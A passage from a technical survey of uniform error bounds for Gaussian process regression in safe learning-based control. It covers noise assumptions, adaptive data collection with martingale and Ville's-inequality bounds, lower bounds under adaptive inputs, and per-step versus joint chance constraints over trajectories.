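In the Bayesian treatment, λ must equal the real noise variance, because it determines how far each record moves the estimate. The frequentist formula only needs a correct R, but many users fit λ to the data and set R = √λ, so errors in the fit affect the noise term too.

Suppose the noise in the one-number example has a standard deviation of 2, but the user still assumes 1. The coverage of the 95 percent credible interval, averaged over the prior, falls to 79 percent. The frequentist band with B = 3 still covers θ = 3 in 99.3 percent of data sets, because it is normally wider than necessary. Users can't rely on this extra width in general, since newer bounds are designed to remove it.

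The standard theorem also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* orders the common assumptions from strong to weak. The strongest is bounded noise, followed by the sub-Gaussian noise that the standard theorem assumes. Next is sub-exponential noise, which allows heavier tails and which the paper illustrates with errors in wind-power forecasts. The weakest assumption is finite variance, which even log-normal noise satisfies. If the noise ε has exponential tails, the mean of exp(sε) is infinite once s is large enough, so no sub-Gaussian constant R is valid and the standard theorem does not apply.

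A user can also change the regression to reduce the influence of outliers. Scampicchio and colleagues mention a Bayesian bound based on Student-t processes, which generalise Gaussian processes. This bound is looser than the Gaussian version but more robust to outliers.

### Bounds for bounded noise

Real sensors and machines often have hard limits, and the sub-Gaussian theorem ignores most of that information. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume independent noise with mean zero that never exceeds E, together with the usual norm bound B. They split the error into bias and noise, as in the standard proof, but apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the weighted noise wᵀε at each input z. With probability at least 1 − δ,

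|g(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ σ_n(z) √(B² − c) + E ‖w‖ √(2 log(2/δ))

The number c, computed by solving an optimisation problem, is a lower bound on the part of the squared norm that the recorded values account for. The formula holds for any λ.

Reed and colleagues averaged this bound over 10,000 test points for several systems, with a squared-exponential kernel, δ = 0.05 and λ = (E/5)². Each figure is a sum over the system's outputs.

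| System | Actual error of the new estimate | New bound | Abbasi-Yadkori's bound | Bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 dimensions | 0.06 | 0.57 | 5.72 | 7.53 |
| Nonlinear, 2 dimensions | 0.09 | 0.94 | 7.47 | 9.29 |
| Simple car, 3 dimensions | 0.10 | 1.13 | 9.61 | 13.67 |
| Second-order car, 5 dimensions | 0.51 | 5.60 | 14.0 | 22.63 |

The new bound is still about ten times the actual error. It is 2.5 to 10 times tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, but part of that advantage comes from the choice of λ. Reed and colleagues ran the two older bounds with λ slightly above 1, although the noise never exceeded 0.2. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound requires that value, but Abbasi-Yadkori's allows a smaller λ, which can give a much narrower band.

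A more serious limitation is that the probabilistic theorem holds only at a single input chosen in advance. Reed and colleagues extend it to a region by taking the largest pointwise width in that region, but their corollary places "for all x" outside the probability, so it is not a uniform error bound. If the errors at 20 distant inputs each had an independent 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, the chance of at least one excess would be 64 percent. *On Uniform Error Bounds* makes the same criticism. The limitation matters because the safety probabilities that Reed and colleagues go on to compute require the limit to hold throughout each part of the state space.

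Their deterministic bound avoids this problem by replacing the noise term with E · Σ|w_i|, the largest value the weighted noise can take, so it holds at all inputs simultaneously. The bound averaged 0.86 in the first system and 10.33 in the last.

### Bounds for heavier tails

*On Uniform Error Bounds*, published in May 2026, gives uniform bounds for all four kinds of noise. It bounds the weighted noise directly at each input and bounds the bias by B√(σ_n² − λ‖w‖²), the exact quantity from the standard proof, which the usual formula rounds up to Bσ_n. It then uses a grid and a union bound to extend the result to the whole region. Lederer and colleagues do much the same for functions drawn from a prior, but here the function is fixed and the probability is over the noise.

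The tails of the noise determine how much the grid costs. For a single data set, δ = 0.05 and a grid of 1,001 points, the noise terms are as follows, apart from an allowance for the gaps between grid points:

| Noise | Noise term |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with constant R | 4.75 · R‖w‖ |
| Bounded by E, with standard deviation s | the smaller of 4.75 · E‖w‖ and 4.75 · s‖w‖ + 7.5 · E max\|w_i\| |
| Sub-exponential with constants ν and α | the larger of 4.75 · ν‖w‖ and 22.6 · α max\|w_i\| |
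| Finite standard deviation s | 200 · s‖w‖ |

On a grid of 100 million points, the sub-Gaussian factor rises only to 6.75, while the finite-variance factor rises to about 63,000. The finite-variance bound uses Chebyshev's inequality, so its factor grows with the inverse square root of the allowed failure probability per grid point, whereas the sub-Gaussian factor depends on the logarithm of that probability. The finite-variance bound requires only very weak assumptions, but it is rarely usable over a whole region.

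In simulations with up to 1,000 records and the same λ for every method, the new bounds for bounded and sub-Gaussian noise gave a smaller band than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. The advantage grew as input dimensions increased from one to three. The second bound of Fiedler and colleagues, for independent noise, was up to 7.5 percent smaller with few records, but it soon became larger because its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of records.

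The paper then repeated its control experiment with chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential. With the bound for sub-exponential noise and 1,000 records, the controller found a provably safe input at 71.6 percent of the test states. With the finite-variance bound, it found none. With a third bound, used when very large recorded values are discarded before the regression, the success rate fell to zero after about 50 records. A user who can justify only a finite variance may therefore get a valid certificate that does not allow the machine to move.

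### Dependent noise and noisy states

The standard frequentist theorem allows some dependence between noise values, but it requires each value to have mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails with parameter R, given everything that happened earlier. Gusts may therefore become stronger after other gusts, but a steady wind that the model omits violates the mean-zero condition.

For example, suppose an engineer takes n records at one input with λ = 0.01 and a kernel of variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 but takes the same value in every record. Averaging the records does not reduce this error, but the posterior standard deviation still shrinks as n grows. With ten records, the 95 percent credible interval contains the true value in only 46 percent of data sets. The frequentist band with B = 3 still has about 96 percent coverage with ten records, but its coverage falls to 51 percent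 with 100 records taken under the same wind.

*On Uniform Error Bounds* includes a version for correlated sub-Gaussian noise, which replaces R‖w‖ with √(wᵀCw), where the matrix C bounds the noise covariance. In the steady-wind example, this term correctly stays near 0.1 however many records there are. The user has to know C or an upper bound on it. The theorem also treats the recorded inputs as fixed numbers, but in data from a single run of a machine, the inputs depend on earlier noise, because each disturbance helps determine the next state, which is the next input.

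Errors in the measured state cause a different problem, because the state is an input to the regression and the usual theorems assume exact inputs. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which deals with safe predictive control, allows sub-Gaussian noise on the observed next state but assumes the current state and control input are known exactly. With a real sensor, the reading used as the next state in one record is usually also the current state in the following record, so the same noise enters the inputs.

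If the sensor reports ẑ when the true input is z, the record becomes

y = g(ẑ) + [ g(z) − g(ẑ) ] + noise

The bracket need not have mean zero, and its size depends on the slope of the unknown function, so the sensor's data sheet cannot give a valid R. With B = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, the slope may be as large as 15, so a position error of 0.01 can change the recorded value by 0.15. In an example with R = 0.1, that is more than the noise itself.

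A hard limit on the sensor error allows a cautious repair. The deterministic bound of Reed and colleagues does not require zero-mean noise, so the engineer can add the largest possible bracket to E, which in this example raises the noise limit from 0.1 to 0.25. This widens the band, but the band then holds for every sensor error within the limit, including a constant offset.

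## Bounds that stay valid while data are collected

The coverage experiments described so far fixed or drew the inputs first, recorded the outputs and then computed the band. A controller that learns while it works updates its model many times and uses earlier results to choose where to measure next. Its engineers usually stop collecting data once the results look good. These practices can raise the failure rate of a correct 95 percent band far above 5 percent.

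### How data collection breaks a valid band

Suppose an engineer repeatedly measures a force at one input, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. After each reading she computes the ordinary 95 percent interval, which is the mean of the n readings so far ± 1.96/√n. Each interval contains the true force in 95 percent of repetitions of the experiment. But the probability that at least one interval misses is 8 percent after two readings, 19 percent after ten and 32 percent after fifty, and it tends to 100 percent as she keeps measuring.

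Stopping as soon as the results look good can turn those misses into false certificates. Suppose the force must exceed a safety limit, the true force is just below it, and the engineer certifies the machine once the lower end of the interval rises above the limit. If she checks the interval only once, the probability of a false certificate is 2.5 percent. If she checks after every reading, for up to fifty readings, it is at least 16 percent.

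Inputs that depend on earlier outcomes can do more damage, even if the engineer computes the band only once. Consider a controller that sends a command a_t to a motor and records

y_t = θ₁ a_t + θ₂ + ε_t

where θ₁ is the motor's gain, θ₂ is a constant offset and ε_t is noise. The controller assumes that the gain is 1, estimates the offset from its records and picks the command that should cancel it. In fact the motor is disconnected, so θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero. Lattimore, in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, simulated these equations as an abstract regression problem, with 1,000 runs of 100,000 records each. When the regression then estimated both numbers from the full data, the estimated gain clustered around 1.

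The commands explain this. In the simulation they work out to

a_t = −(ε₁/2 + ε₂/3 + … + ε_{t−1}/t)

A high first reading lowers all later commands, so it is paired with a comparatively high command. A low first reading raises the later commands, so it is paired with a comparatively low one. In both cases, the regression associates higher commands with higher readings. By the end, the posterior standard deviation of the gain is about 0.3, so the usual 95 percent interval is roughly 1 ± 0.6, which excludes the true value. According to Lattimore's theory, the root-mean-square error for these settings is at least 3.1 posterior standard deviations, compared with at most 1 if the commands were fixed in advance.

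This happens even without deliberate exploration, because each state along a trajectory already contains earlier disturbances. For example, a cart that moves only when a disturbance w_t pushes it follows x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t. If we fit a slope and an offset to predict each recorded position from the previous one, the ordinary 95 percent interval for the slope contains the true value, 1, in only about 70 percent of long runs.

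In their 2024 paper on SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues therefore ask for a band that holds after every update as well as at every input.

### Spreading the failure level over updates

The simplest remedy for repeated looks gives each update its own failure level and makes the levels add up to δ. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the choice

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

works for an unlimited number of updates. Srinivas and colleagues use this schedule, which gives the following multipliers for δ = 0.05:

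| Update | Failure level δ_t | Multiplier at one input | Multiplier on 1,001 grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The one-input column uses exact normal probabilities, and the grid column uses the formula √(2 log(M/δ_t)).

The schedule assigns 61 percent of δ to the first update and 94 percent to the first ten, which is wasteful if the early models are too uncertain to use. An engineer who knows that there will be 100 updates can assign δ/100 to each, which keeps the multiplier at one input at 3.5 throughout. Counting model versions instead of records also lowers the multiplier. If the controller fits its model after the first record and refits it each time the number of records doubles, the version with 1,024 records is the eleventh, and its multiplier is 3.7 instead of 5.5.

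How much a bound must widen to cover all data sizes depends heavily on the tails of the noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* applies the same schedule to all its bounds. On a grid of 1,001 points, covering all data sizes raises the factor at record 100 from 4.75 to 6.5 for sub-Gaussian noise, and from 200 to about 26,000 for noise with only a finite variance.

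A budget accounts for repeated looks, but it can't fix a bound that is already invalid at a single look because the inputs were adaptive. The noise part of the prediction error is a weighted sum wᵀε, and the usual inequalities for such sums require weights that do not depend on the noise. When earlier noise influences the inputs, it also influences the weights. *On Uniform Error Bounds* calls uniformity over time especially interesting for safe Bayesian optimization, but its theorem treats the inputs as fixed, so it does not cover the way SafeOpt chooses them. Its comparison favours the newer bounds over Abbasi-Yadkori's, which does cover adaptive inputs, but the inputs in that comparison were drawn without using the outputs, so it somewhat overstates the newer bounds' advantage.

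In principle, a union bound could cover every sequence of inputs the algorithm might choose. With 1,001 possible inputs and 100 records, there are 1,001¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the multiplier at a single prediction point would be about 37.

### One bound for all data sizes

The multiplier with the log-determinant avoids both problems, but the earlier derivation treated the inputs as fixed and used Markov's inequality at one data size. A proof that allows adaptive inputs and covers all data sizes has to handle the noise one record at a time.

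Pick any function h before data collection starts, and define

M_n(h) = exp( Σ_{i=1}^n [ h(z_i) ε_i/R − h(z_i)²/2 ] ), with M_0(h) = 1

M_n(h) can be thought of as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the noise, with h(z_i) as the size and direction of the i-th bet. The controller chooses z_i before ε_i occurs, so h(z_i) is already a known number at that point. Under the sub-Gaussian condition, exp(h(z_i)ε_i/R) has mean at most exp(h(z_i)²/2), given everything that has happened so far. Each new factor in M_n(h) therefore has mean at most 1, so the fortune doesn't grow on average. A sequence with this property is called a supermartingale. The argument holds for any method of choosing z_i, as long as the controller makes the choice before the noise occurs.

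No single h is a good bet against every pattern of noise. The method of mixtures therefore splits the starting money over all of them, by averaging M_n(h) over random functions h drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k/λ. The average of nonnegative supermartingales is again a nonnegative supermartingale. At the recorded inputs, the values of h are jointly normal with covariance K_n/λ, so the average is the Gaussian integral from the earlier derivation:

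M_n = det(I + K_n/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( S_n/2R² ), with S_n = εᵀ K_n (K_n + λI)⁻¹ ε

The log-determinant comes from the first factor, which accounts for spreading the money over many bets. With 100 records at one input, k = 1 and λ = 1, the determinant is 101, so the factor is about one tenth. If the kernel matrix has many large eigenvalues, the noise can push the estimate in many different directions, and some of the money must be bet on each.

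The last step is Ville's inequality. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1,

P( M_n ≥ 1/δ for some n ) ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the gambler quits the first time her fortune reaches 1/δ. Quitting early can't turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so her expected final fortune is still at most 1. If she quits, she has at least 1/δ, so the probability that she quits is at most δ. Ville's inequality gives this bound for all n at once, and so for any stopping rule, whereas Markov's inequality gives it only for a single n chosen in advance.

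With probability at least 1 − δ, then, M_n stays below 1/δ forever. Taking logarithms gives the limit on S_n from the earlier derivation, now for every n at once. The band with the earlier multiplier is therefore a time-uniform bound, with a single δ and no schedule. The noise terms below are for λ = R² = 1 and δ = 0.05:

| Records | Budget over updates, one prediction input, fixed design | Martingale, all records at one input | Martingale, records far apart |
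|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 26.4 |

The bounds in the martingale columns hold for all prediction inputs and for adaptive designs. The last column is an extreme case, because a thousand uncorrelated inputs fit only into a very large or high-dimensional region.

Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a proof of this kind that avoids probability distributions on infinite-dimensional spaces. They project the problem onto its first N basis functions, apply the known finite-dimensional result and let N grow. Their main theorem is correct, but the corollary that restates it with the kernel matrix puts 1/δ inside a square root that should cover only the determinant. This halves the term 2 log(1/δ), so the band is too narrow. With δ = 0.05, the printed corollary guarantees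 only that the failure probability is at most √0.05, or about 22 percent.

Trajectory data can meet the condition on the inputs because the state and the command at step t exist before the disturbance w_t acts. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, published in August 2026, states its theorem for inputs of this kind and uses it for predictive control. It replaces the kernel with M sine and cosine functions, which makes large data sets practical, since the computation for exact regression grows with the cube of the number of records. The log-determinant is then at most M log(1 + nv/(λM)), where v is the prior variance, so it grows logarithmically with n, but the band needs extra terms for the part of g that the M functions cannot represent.

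The proof allows an engineer to stop whenever she likes and choose the next input by any rule, including a hunch based on earlier readings. It doesn't apply if she deletes a record because its value looks odd, since the decision to keep a record would then depend on that record's own noise. It also doesn't apply if she tries several values of λ on the finished data and reports the narrowest band, unless she divides δ among them.

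### Adaptive choice under a correct prior

Choosing inputs based on earlier data is much less of a problem for Bayesian credible bounds. They stay valid, even if the choice is randomised, because the probability of choosing z_i given the earlier records does not depend on g and so cancels from the posterior. This requires the choice to use only the recorded data. If a technician avoids certain inputs because he can hear the gearbox grinding, his choices carry information about g that the posterior leaves out.

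The disconnected motor example is consistent with this. Under a standard normal prior for the gain and the offset, the credible intervals contain the true values 95 percent of the time on average over the prior, even with those commands. Coverage is poor when the gain and offset are both zero, and above 95 percent at some other values. Zero is the most likely pair under that prior, so a user can't count on good coverage near the centre of the prior once the inputs are adaptive. Coverage was best at the centre in the one-number example, which had a single fixed measurement.

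For the same reason, the engineer can use any stopping rule that depends only on the data, and her final interval will still have 95 percent credibility.

The probability that all the intervals contain θ is lower than the probability that any one of them does. Suppose the engineer in the one-number example keeps measuring and computes a new 95 percent credible interval each time. If the interval from the prior counts as the first, the probability that at least one of the first fifty misses θ is 32 percent, the same as for the repeated readings of the force, because the errors, in units of their posterior standard deviations, have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any single interval remains trustworthy because she does not know θ, so her stopping rule cannot pick out the misses.

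A Bayesian who collects data, stops and deploys one model doesn't need to divide the allowed failure probability among time steps. But if a controller relies on each version of the model in turn, its guarantee has to cover all of them. Srinivas and colleagues include the factor π²t²/6 in their multiplier for this reason, even though their theorem assumes the prior is exactly right.

### The price of adaptive inputs

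For inputs fixed in advance, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, quote a multiplier for a single prediction point:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 log(2/δ))

When the inputs are fixed in advance, the multiplier for a single prediction point does not depend on n, the number of records. A version for all prediction points adds a term of order d log n under the square root, where d is the number of input dimensions. The multiplier for adaptive inputs replaces that term with the log-determinant, which can be as large as 2γ, where γ is the largest information gain that n inputs can give.

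For a Matérn kernel, γ grows roughly like n^(d/(2ν+d)). With ν = 5/2, a hundred times as much data raises the noise term by a factor of about 1.5 in one input dimension and about 3.5 in six. The growth of γ also weakens the guarantees for algorithms that search for a good controller setting. Their standard performance measure is regret, the total amount by which the trials fall short of the best setting. The usual bound on regret is proportional to γ√n, which grows faster than n when ν is below d/2, so the bound is then uninformative.

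Vakili and colleagues asked whether the bound has to include the information gain. They expected that a better proof could replace the information gain with a term of order d log n, as in the bound for fixed inputs.

Lattimore answered the question in 2023 for a continuous-time version of the problem, in which records arrive as an unbroken stream. The construction generalises the motor example. It has two equally likely hypotheses: either all coefficients are zero, or the first is 1 and the rest are random. The design keeps choosing the first coordinate of the input so that the second hypothesis, with its current best estimates, also predicts a response of zero. The posterior probability of each hypothesis therefore stays at exactly one half. No estimator can do better than guess 1/2 for the first coefficient, but the regression's formal variance for it keeps shrinking as if the data were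 informative. With two coefficients, 100,000 records and λ = 1, the smallest possible mean-square error is 2.9 times that variance.

The result also exposed errors in the covering arguments of two published papers, one of them co-written by Lattimore. Both had claimed narrower bounds for least squares with adaptive inputs.

For kernels with infinitely many basis functions, Lattimore's lower bound matches the known upper bound up to logarithmic factors, but only for the regression estimate. The lower bound also requires a region of inputs that grows with n. It left the original question, with separate records, unproved, though simulations suggested the same answer. Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that answer in November 2026, in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*. In the worst case over kernels, the square root of the information gain is unavoidable.

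Their inputs are pairs (a, b), with a between −1 and 1 and b a position on a circle. The kernel is the sum of a linear part and a periodic part,

k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = a a′ + Σ_l α_l cos(l(b − b′))

where α_l is proportional to l^(−2s) and s sets the smoothness. The true function is −B·a, which has norm B. The design sends b around the circle twenty times, stopping at the same evenly spaced points on each lap. Because the function is −B·a, adding B·a to an earlier reading recovers its noise. The design sets each new a to a small weighted sum of these earlier noise values, with weights that it calculates from the kernel matrix. As with the motor, the regression then mistakes noise for an effect of a. The flexible periodic part plays the role that the offset played there, with many more coefficients to confuse.

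Hu and Simchi-Levi look at the prediction at one point chosen beforehand, a = 1 and b = 0. For large enough n, with probability at least 6/11, the error there is at least

c · ( B + (R/√λ) · √(2γ) )

posterior standard deviations, where c depends only on s. Since 6/11 is more than one half, any fixed multiplier that is valid at a failure level of one half or less has to be at least this large. The posterior standard deviation at the point does not shrink towards zero, so the error itself grows with the number of records, in proportion to n^(1/(4s)).

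The theorem concerns the growth rate, and its constants are tiny. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the conditions in the proof hold only when there are at least about a trillion records. A better constant in the multiplier and a narrower band for the few hundred records of a typical control experiment are both still possible. Lattimore's simulations are better evidence that the effect matters in practice, since the effect appeared with 1,000 records in a kernel example and with 100,000 in the two-coefficient example.

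Hu and Simchi-Levi also leave open the cases that control engineers care about most, Matérn and squared-exponential kernels without a linear term. Their proof uses the linear part of the kernel, whose coefficient the design steers, and nobody had shown whether the same inflation occurs without it. A sharper bound may exist for those kernels, but until someone proves one, an engineer with adaptive data has no justification for dropping the log-determinant.

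Changing the experiment can sometimes avoid the wider band that adaptive data collection requires. The posterior standard deviation does not depend on the recorded values, so a rule that always measures where it is largest counts as a fixed design, provided the kernel and the region stay fixed. SafeOpt does not qualify because its safe set depends on the readings. Vakili and colleagues mention algorithms that choose all the inputs of a batch before it starts and compute the band from that batch alone. Data thinning adds artificial noise to split each reading into two independent parts, one for choosing inputs and one for computing the band. Batches and thinning suit controller tuning, where each trial starts afresh with settings that the engineer picks. They do not help within a single trajectory, because the physical disturbance moves the machine to its next state however the engineer processes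 the records.

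## From one step to a whole trajectory

Freezing the model ends the problem of repeated updates, but a single run still relies on many predictions. A controller that makes ten decisions a second uses 100 predictions in ten seconds. Suppose each prediction comes with a 95 percent interval for the unknown function g at the current state. The probability that all 100 intervals contain the true value can be close to zero or as high as 95 percent, depending on how the errors at different steps are related.

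### A hundred steps at 95 percent

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities, which gives 100 · 0.05 = 5. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, as it already is at 20 steps. If the errors at different steps were independent, all 100 intervals would be correct with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With a uniform error bound, there is a 95 percent probability that the band contains g at every input in the region, and therefore at every step, whether there are 100 or a million, as long as the machine stays in the region.

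The uniform band has to be wider to achieve this, since the first two answers are for intervals with a multiplier of only 1.96. An engineer who wants 95 percent for the whole run from single-input intervals can allow each step a failure probability of δ/100 = 0.0005, which raises the multiplier to about 3.5. Assuming independence would lower it only from 3.48 to 3.47, so there is little reason to assume it.

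The multiplier keeps rising with the length of the run, from 4.56 for 10,000 steps to 5.27 for 360,000 steps, which is an hour at 100 steps a second. A band that covers all 1,001 grid points of the earlier example needs a multiplier of 4.06 for a run of any length. This figure uses exact normal probabilities and ignores the gaps between grid points. Beyond about 1,000 steps, covering the whole grid takes a smaller multiplier than dividing the allowed failure probability among the steps.

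### Errors that repeat and states that are not chosen in advance

The function g does not change while the machine runs, so if the model underestimates the friction at some speed, it will underestimate it again the next time the machine reaches that speed. A hovering drone visits nearly the same state 100 times, so its 100 intervals are practically one interval, and they are all correct together with probability 95 percent. If a machine instead passes through 100 states so far apart that the errors are unrelated, the probability is 0.6 percent. For a normal posterior and inputs chosen in advance, every other case lies between these two. The lower bound follows from Šidák's inequality, by which jointly normal errors with mean zero all stay within symmetric limits at least as often as independent errors would.

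The intervals also have to hold at the inputs the run visits. A single-input interval has its stated level only if the choice of input does not depend on the error there. During a run, g helps determine the next input. Suppose a marble in a gently shaken tray comes to rest in the deepest of 20 hollows, and the model predicts the same depth for all of them, with independent normal errors. Each hollow's interval contains its true depth with probability 95 percent. But the depth of the deepest hollow, where the marble stops, lies outside its interval with probability 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. A union bound therefore has to cover all 20 hollows, even though the marble comes to rest in only one. A budget of δ/100 per step can fail for the same reason, because it is based on the number of steps and not on the number of places where the machine might have gone.

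Under the frequentist reading, if the engineer replays commands she wrote before collecting the data and no disturbances act, the visited states are unknown but fixed. Single-input intervals then keep their confidence level at those states, and the budget works. Usually, however, the controller plans with the learned model, so the training noise affects both the band and the trajectory. In a proof in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018) note that the value of their safety function at a visited point is random, even though the function is deterministic, because earlier measurements influenced the choice of the point.

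### Per-step and joint guarantees

Control engineers call a limit on the probability of breaking a constraint a chance constraint. For a safe set X, it comes in two forms:

per step: P(x_t ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ, for every t

joint: P(x_t ∈ X for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, the longer version of a 2018 paper by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, defines δ-safety as the joint form and contrasts it with the per-step form common in predictive control. In a fleet of 100 drones, a per-step level of 95 percent allows five drones to be outside their corridors at each step. These can be five different drones each time, so after 20 steps every drone may have left its corridor once. At the same level, the joint form allows only five drones ever to leave.

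The per-step and whole-trajectory limits agree if leaving the safe set is irreversible and the model represents it that way. A drone that crashes at any point in a 100-step run is still crashed at step 100, so a limit on the probability of being crashed at step 100 covers the whole run. Most models have no crashed state, so a simulated drone can pass through a wall and return to the safe set.

The state usually has several coordinates, and each needs its own interval at every step. Six coordinates over 100 steps give 600 intervals, and allowing each a failure probability of δ/600 raises the multiplier from 3.48 to 3.93. The increase is smaller in a uniform bound. Vignola and colleagues adapt the bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan by replacing log(1/δ) with log(d/δ), where d is the number of coordinates. If the information gain γ is 20 and δ = 0.05, going from one coordinate to six raises the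 noise term √(2(γ + 1 + log(d/δ))) from 6.93 to 7.18.

Koller and colleagues instead treat the coordinate's number as an additional input to a single function, so that one δ covers all coordinates. The information gain must then include the records of every coordinate. For six separately modelled coordinates with a gain of 20 each, it is at least 120, and the same formula gives a noise term of 15.7, which is much larger than the term obtained by dividing δ among the coordinates.

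### One fixed unknown or fresh noise at every step

Dependence between steps makes it more likely that all the intervals are correct together. It can also make large errors in the machine's position more likely, because errors with the same sign add up. Some methods don't account for this because they treat the model error as independent noise at every step.

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, show the effect in a system with a single unknown number. The state starts at 0 and moves at a constant speed θ, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Its position is

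x(t) = θt

with variance t². The questionable substitution replaces θ dt with the increments of a Brownian motion, a path made of independent random pushes. The position is then W(t), with variance t. At t = 100 the true standard deviation is 100, but the substitute gives 10. An engineer who trusted the substitute would expect the machine to be within ±19.6 at that time with probability 95 percent. The real probability is 16 percent.

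This example also shows the difference between per-step and joint chance constraints. A Brownian path can leave the limits and return, so the probability that it stays within ±19.6 until t = 100 is only 90 percent. If the speed is constant, a machine inside the limits at t = 100 has been inside them the whole time, so the per-step and joint probabilities are equal.

Lew and colleagues then add feedback. The state follows dx/dt = (θ + k)x, where θ is normal with mean θ̄ and variance 1, and the engineer sets the gain k to −(θ̄ + 1). For a fixed θ the solution is

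x(t) = x(0) · exp((θ + k)t)

The exponent θ + k is normal with mean −1 and variance 1, so it is positive with probability 16 percent, and in those cases the state grows without limit. Under the substitution the solution becomes

x(t) = x(0) · exp(−1.5t + W(t))

which tends to zero with probability one, because W(t) grows more slowly than t. At t = 10, the probability that the state has grown more than tenfold is 11 percent for a fixed θ and about two in 100 million under fresh noise. An engineer who wants 95 percent of the possible machines to be stable needs k = −(θ̄ + 1.645).

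According to Lew and colleagues, four papers published between 2015 and 2021 made this substitution, including work on adaptive control and on planning trajectories with learned dynamics. The papers' stability proofs use tools for Markov processes, in which the past affects the future only through the present state. A system with a fixed unknown parameter is not a Markov process, because its past path carries information about the parameter. The guarantees therefore may not hold for the real machine.

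The same mistake occurs in discrete time. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) describe it as setting the covariances between different steps to zero. In one of their examples, the state follows x_{t+1} = 0.95 x_t + θ plus noise. They simulated 20,000 trajectories and found a much smaller spread when they drew θ anew at every step. The table shows the ranges that the state eventually occupies in this example, and adds a second system in which the state changes sides at every step. It leaves out the noise and gives θ a standard deviation of 1.

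| System | One θ for the whole run, 95 percent range | Fresh θ at every step, 95 percent range | Worst θ between −1.96 and 1.96 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_{t+1} = 0.95 x_t + θ | ±39.2 | ±6.3 | ±39.2 |
| x_{t+1} = −0.95 x_t + θ | ±1.0 | ±6.3 | ±39.2 |

In the first system, a constant push builds up to 20θ, whereas fresh pushes partly cancel. In the second, a constant push largely cancels itself at the next step, so fresh noise overstates the uncertainty sixfold. Lew and colleagues raise the possibility that fresh noise is sometimes a cautious substitute, as it is in the second system, but an engineer who doesn't know g may not know which case applies. The worst-case range is valid in both systems, but in the second it is 39 times wider than necessary.

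Finer time steps can make the error worse. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, study the equation dx/dt = −ax + b with an unknown constant b of variance v. The state settles at b/a, which has variance v/a². They then apply a common prediction method called moment matching, which computes a mean and a variance for each new state and treats the state as unrelated to the unknown function. With time steps of length h, the predicted variance settles at

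(v/a²) · ah/(2 − ah)

This tends to zero as h shrinks. For a = 1 and h = 0.1, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the state with probability 35 percent, and for h = 0.01 the probability is only 11 percent. With a smaller h, the method draws more pushes per second and they cancel more fully, although the real push never changes. Ridderbusch and colleagues derive the missing covariance between the state and b, and including it restores the correct variance.

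For a general Gaussian process, Hewing and colleagues describe a simulation that keeps g fixed. Without disturbances, the program draws a value of g at the first state, computes the next state and adds the drawn value to the data set as if it were a measurement. It then draws the next value from the updated posterior, so if the simulated machine returns to an earlier state, it gets the same value of g again. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps. A faster alternative is to approximate g by a finite sum of basis functions and draw the weights once per run.

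### One event for the whole run

In Koller and colleagues' method, every step relies on the same event, that the band is correct. If the band is correct and the current state lies in its ellipsoid, the next state must lie in the next ellipsoid. Chaining 100 of these implications uses no more of δ than one does, so they avoid multiplying or adding probabilities over steps.

One step of the proof requires the band to be uniform. Koller and colleagues first assume only that, for each data set, the intervals are jointly correct at T arbitrarily picked inputs. To certify a trajectory, they pick the states that the real machine will visit. Those states depend on g, so an assumption about inputs fixed in advance would not cover them. The argument still holds for their Gaussian-process model because they also quote a lemma that covers all inputs and coordinates at once.

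The last column of the table gives the drawback of step-by-step propagation. Each ellipsoid allows for the worst value of g at its step, even if no single function could take the worst values at all steps. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for this reason in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. They draw N functions from the posterior and simulate each plan under every one of them, keeping each function fixed throughout a run. If one of the functions is within a tolerance ε of g everywhere, the real trajectory stays within a computable distance of that function's trajectory. This distance also allows for bounded disturbances. The guarantee holds jointly over all time steps and requires only that g have a bounded norm, not that it be a draw from the Gaussian process.

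The required number of functions is roughly

N = log(2/δ) · exp(C + φ)

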